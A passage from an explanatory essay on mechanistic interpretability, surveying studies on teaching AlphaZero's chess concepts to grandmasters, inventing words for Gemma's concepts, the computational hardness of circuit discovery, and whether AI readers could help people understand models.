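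Schut and colleagues failed to teach at least one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed it in a later one. The team had also screened out concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, and their method could only find concepts that correspond to a single direction. So the study supports Olah's hope that people can learn some alien concepts with effort, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn.

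The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but they saw none of its internal activity and could not have said how to change its play.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack, and for human concepts that models get wrong. They expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as models become more capable.

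Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe anything, but they argue that new words are still useful because a description can be too long to use. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't easily form words such as "houseboat". They also argue that new words help researchers avoid wishful thinking. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar label reminds them that they still have to find out what the neuron tracks.

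To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a version of Gemma, an open language model from Google. They trained the vector for that word and left the model's other weights unchanged. In one experiment, the new word stood for "diverse". When the team repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it usually said 5 or 7. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding a given number within ten tries, but Gemma had only about a 20% chance within 100. Using the new word in the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

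That experiment taught a human concept to a model. Another created a word for Gemma's own standard for a good answer. The team trained the word on answers that Gemma had scored highly or poorly. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A request for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, which shows that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores.

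This observation is useful but modest, and it came from reading the answers rather than from the word. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. The word makes Gemma's idea of a good answer easier to investigate, but someone still has to work out what that idea is.

### Is there a short description to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the obstacle is in the model. Large language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another in weak and irregular ways. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect tracing neurons to explain a model's behaviour.

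They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can only work with explanations of perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would therefore have to leave out unusual cases, where the greatest risks often arise. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, saying that if simple rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

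A network's size doesn't settle the matter, though. The network for modular addition has 226,000 weights, yet one short formula describes nearly everything it does. A programmer could replace it with a single line of code, but training isn't designed to find the smallest possible solution. Size is better evidence with a large language model, which has to store a vast number of facts. No rule would let us work out every capital city or the founding date of every journal. But a telephone directory is also long, and we can explain how to use one in a sentence. A model might likewise use a simple method to look up facts, even if the facts themselves have no short description.

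A short account can also reveal unusual cases, such as the code symbols that disrupt line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But researchers found those symbols by looking closely at particular attention heads, so a one-paragraph summary might not have been enough to find them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features, after disappointing results. The features were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In an earlier DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months identifying a group of components for one task, but the components performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. These results are good evidence that the methods had serious limits, but weaker evidence that no short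 description exists, since better methods might find one.

The AI Frontiers article recommends trying to understand models by starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Its supporters say they have used such patterns to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. This kind of control would pass the test of intervention, but a researcher can strengthen a pattern associated with honesty without knowing why the model was dishonest.

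The idea that exact descriptions exist only below the level of ordinary concepts is much older. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) discusses neural networks as models of the mind, with each number in a network corresponding to something finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky claimed that complete and precise laws of thought exist only at this finer level, which lies between neurons and concepts, and that descriptions using ordinary concepts and rules are approximations.

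If Smolensky's claim holds for language models, every readable account of one will have exceptions. This fits findings about arithmetic, where rules and helices capture much of what a model does but never quite all of it. A readable account could still be useful, since an approximation may predict most answers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a description is long because the model is complicated or because people lack the right word. For example, describing how Claude compares line lengths takes much longer using features than using positions on a curve.

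### The cost of finding the right parts

Even if a simple circuit exists, finding it may take too long. This would be a problem for any reader, whether human or machine. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work grows with the size of the network. One version of the task starts with a network M, an input x and a number u. The goal is to find a circuit C that has at most u neurons and gives the same output as the network by itself:

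C(x) = M(x), with |C| ≤ u

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A clever method could skip most of them, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the task are NP-hard. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The difficulty remains in networks with only a few layers, and many versions are still hard even if we accept an answer close to the best one.

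These results are about the worst case. Any fast method will fail on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like the ones that training produces. Computers routinely solve large scheduling problems whose general form is NP-hard, because real schedules often have structure that makes the problem easier. Trained networks may have helpful structure too.

Adolfi and colleagues studied the worst case because researchers don't know what structure they can safely assume. They also think the failures of existing methods suggest that real networks are hard. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits one common method finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. But an unreliable method could also produce this result, even if the underlying task is not especially hard.

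The smallest circuit doesn't necessarily give the most insight. The explanation of modular addition covers hundreds of neurons, but people can understand it because the neurons follow a common pattern. A circuit of 20 neurons could be as small as possible and still make no sense to anyone.

Researchers can save a lot of time by searching only for a set of components from which no single one can be removed, but that set may still contain components that aren't needed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reproduces the second. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a search has narrowed it down to three components. One copies the second input, and the other two both copy the first, so they cancel each other out. Removing any one of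 the three gives wrong answers, so a search that removes one component at a time will stop here. But if we remove both copies of the first input, the remaining component still gives the right answer for every input.

Searching one component at a time is fairly quick, since the number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues describe the even easier goal of finding a circuit with at least one component it can't work without. In a network with a million components, this takes about 20 tests. A researcher then knows one place to intervene, but the circuit may contain many components that contribute nothing.

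Hadad and colleagues also used software that proves facts about a network's behaviour to find circuits in standard image models. These circuits are guaranteed to stay close to the full model's output for every input in a small region around chosen images. Circuits found by testing samples instead could disagree with the model after tiny changes to an image. So the worst-case results don't rule out useful guarantees for some trained networks, although those networks are far smaller than a modern language model. A guarantee also doesn't make a circuit easier for a person to read.

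### Studying the organisation of the whole

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that the problem lies in how researchers work. They object that many methods answer only a narrow question about a particular output, such as which part of an image influenced it most. People can collect many such answers without learning how the system works.

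CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. A method that highlights influential parts of the image will point to the label, but it won't explain why the label influenced the classification more than the apple did. Researchers who studied CLIP more systematically found that some of its neurons respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and lets us predict that other labels will cause similar ones.

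Kästner and Crook recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a behaviour into smaller tasks, find the parts that carry out each task, and then try to rebuild the mechanism. They would combine several kinds of evidence and revise their account as they went.

Olah and his colleagues identified a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, along with the earlier neurons that feed into them. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Its first neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. The team checked the neurons' responses to photographs and artificial images. One member then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did.

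Olah's team concluded that a few English sentences are enough to describe the algorithm behind the 50,000 parameters. This is a good reply to the claim that large numbers of parts can't have a short description. Kästner and Crook explain that the same pattern often recurs in a network, so researchers don't have to study every parameter separately. They answer the worry about missing concepts by pointing out that scientists regularly invent new ones. Although nobody fully understands the brain, researchers can record everything that happens in an artificial network and change any part of it.

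But the curve detectors are an unusually favourable case, because they are near the start of the network, where it handles simple shapes, and everyone already knows what a curve is. Filan objected that the work involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which would be hard to do for a large model. In ARC's case, most of the trained neurons didn't match those in the hand-built network. Even researchers who search systematically for organisation can find that the network is less tidy than the mechanism they had in mind.

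Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one model will carry over to others, because systems that do complex tasks efficiently may arrive at similar solutions. The evidence is mixed. Researchers found similar two-stage circuits for state capitals in Claude and Llama, but recurrent networks that do the same task equally well can differ greatly inside. If researchers had to investigate every model separately, they would struggle to keep up with new ones.

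### Would an AI reader help?

AI systems could do much of this work faster than people. Hubinger has suggested an "amplified overseer", a person who examines a model with the help of other AI systems. Researchers are already automating the work of describing circuits, and Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to help test whether the pieces of their decomposition were readable.

An AI reader could compare far more neurons than a person and try many more hypotheses about how they fit together. It might also recognise patterns for which people have no concept. But NP-hardness applies to computers as well as people, so a faster reader could handle larger cases, but the problem would still be hard. If a model has no short description, an AI system can't find one either, although it may be able to use a much longer one.

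The hardest part may be conveying to a person what the AI system has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words in a small version of Gemma, each on examples of one kind of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. Gemma was given no definitions of these words, but when asked, it could often describe what they meant.

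To test these descriptions, the team put each one into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. On average, the words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83% of the way. Some descriptions did much worse. One word made Gemma use "like" as often as the training examples did, but its description achieved only 32% of that change.

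Gemma also produced explanations that worked without making sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms for a word that led to single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. They call such expressions machine-only synonyms.

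The concept in this example, a short answer, is familiar, and "lack" is an ordinary English word. People can now use the word to shorten a model's answers, but they don't know why it works, and nobody would guess its effect from the word alone. An AI system could therefore give an explanation that is brief, accurate and useful to other AI systems but gives a person very little insight.

A person could also ask an AI reader what a model would do on each new input. Reliable answers would be useful for safety, and ARC is willing to accept estimates without a readable explanation. But the person would get predictions without reasons, just as they would by running the model themselves.

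Researchers could adapt the chess study to test whether people have understood an explanation. Schut and colleagues took away AlphaZero's calculations before giving the grandmasters new puzzles. Researchers could show people an AI system's explanation of a language model, take it away, and ask them to predict the model's answers to new prompts. Comparing their predictions with those of a second group, who had seen only examples of the model's answers, would show how much of any improvement was due to the explanation.
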